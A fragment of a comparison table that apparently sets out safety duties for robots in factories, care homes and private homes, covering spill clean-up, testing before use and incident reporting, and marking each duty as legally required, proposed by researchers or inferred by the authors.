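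| Clearing up | **Required** by workplace law in many countries: the employer keeps floors safe. | **Required** by workplace law, as in a factory. **Inference:** the robot alerts staff and keeps residents away from a spill. | **Proposed** by Tsai and colleagues: the robot's duty lasts until the floor is safe. **Inference:** if it cannot dry the floor, it warns the user and calls someone who can. |
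| Evidence before use | **Required** in factories under ISO 10218: a risk assessment of the actual workplace. Experiments with volunteers normally need ethics approval. | **Inference:** tests in a mock apartment with older people, then a supervised trial with residents. | **Proposed** by participants in *Who Owns The Robot?*: tests on diverse people. **Inference:** supervised home trials, then a gradual release. |
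| Incident reporting | **Required** in many countries: employers report serious injuries at work. **Inference:** researchers also share near misses. | **Required** in many countries: the home reports serious injuries to residents. **Inference:** the manufacturer receives a copy. | **Required** in the EU for consumer products: the manufacturer reports deaths and serious injuries it learns of. **Inference:** users and carers can report an injury or near miss by voice or with one button. |
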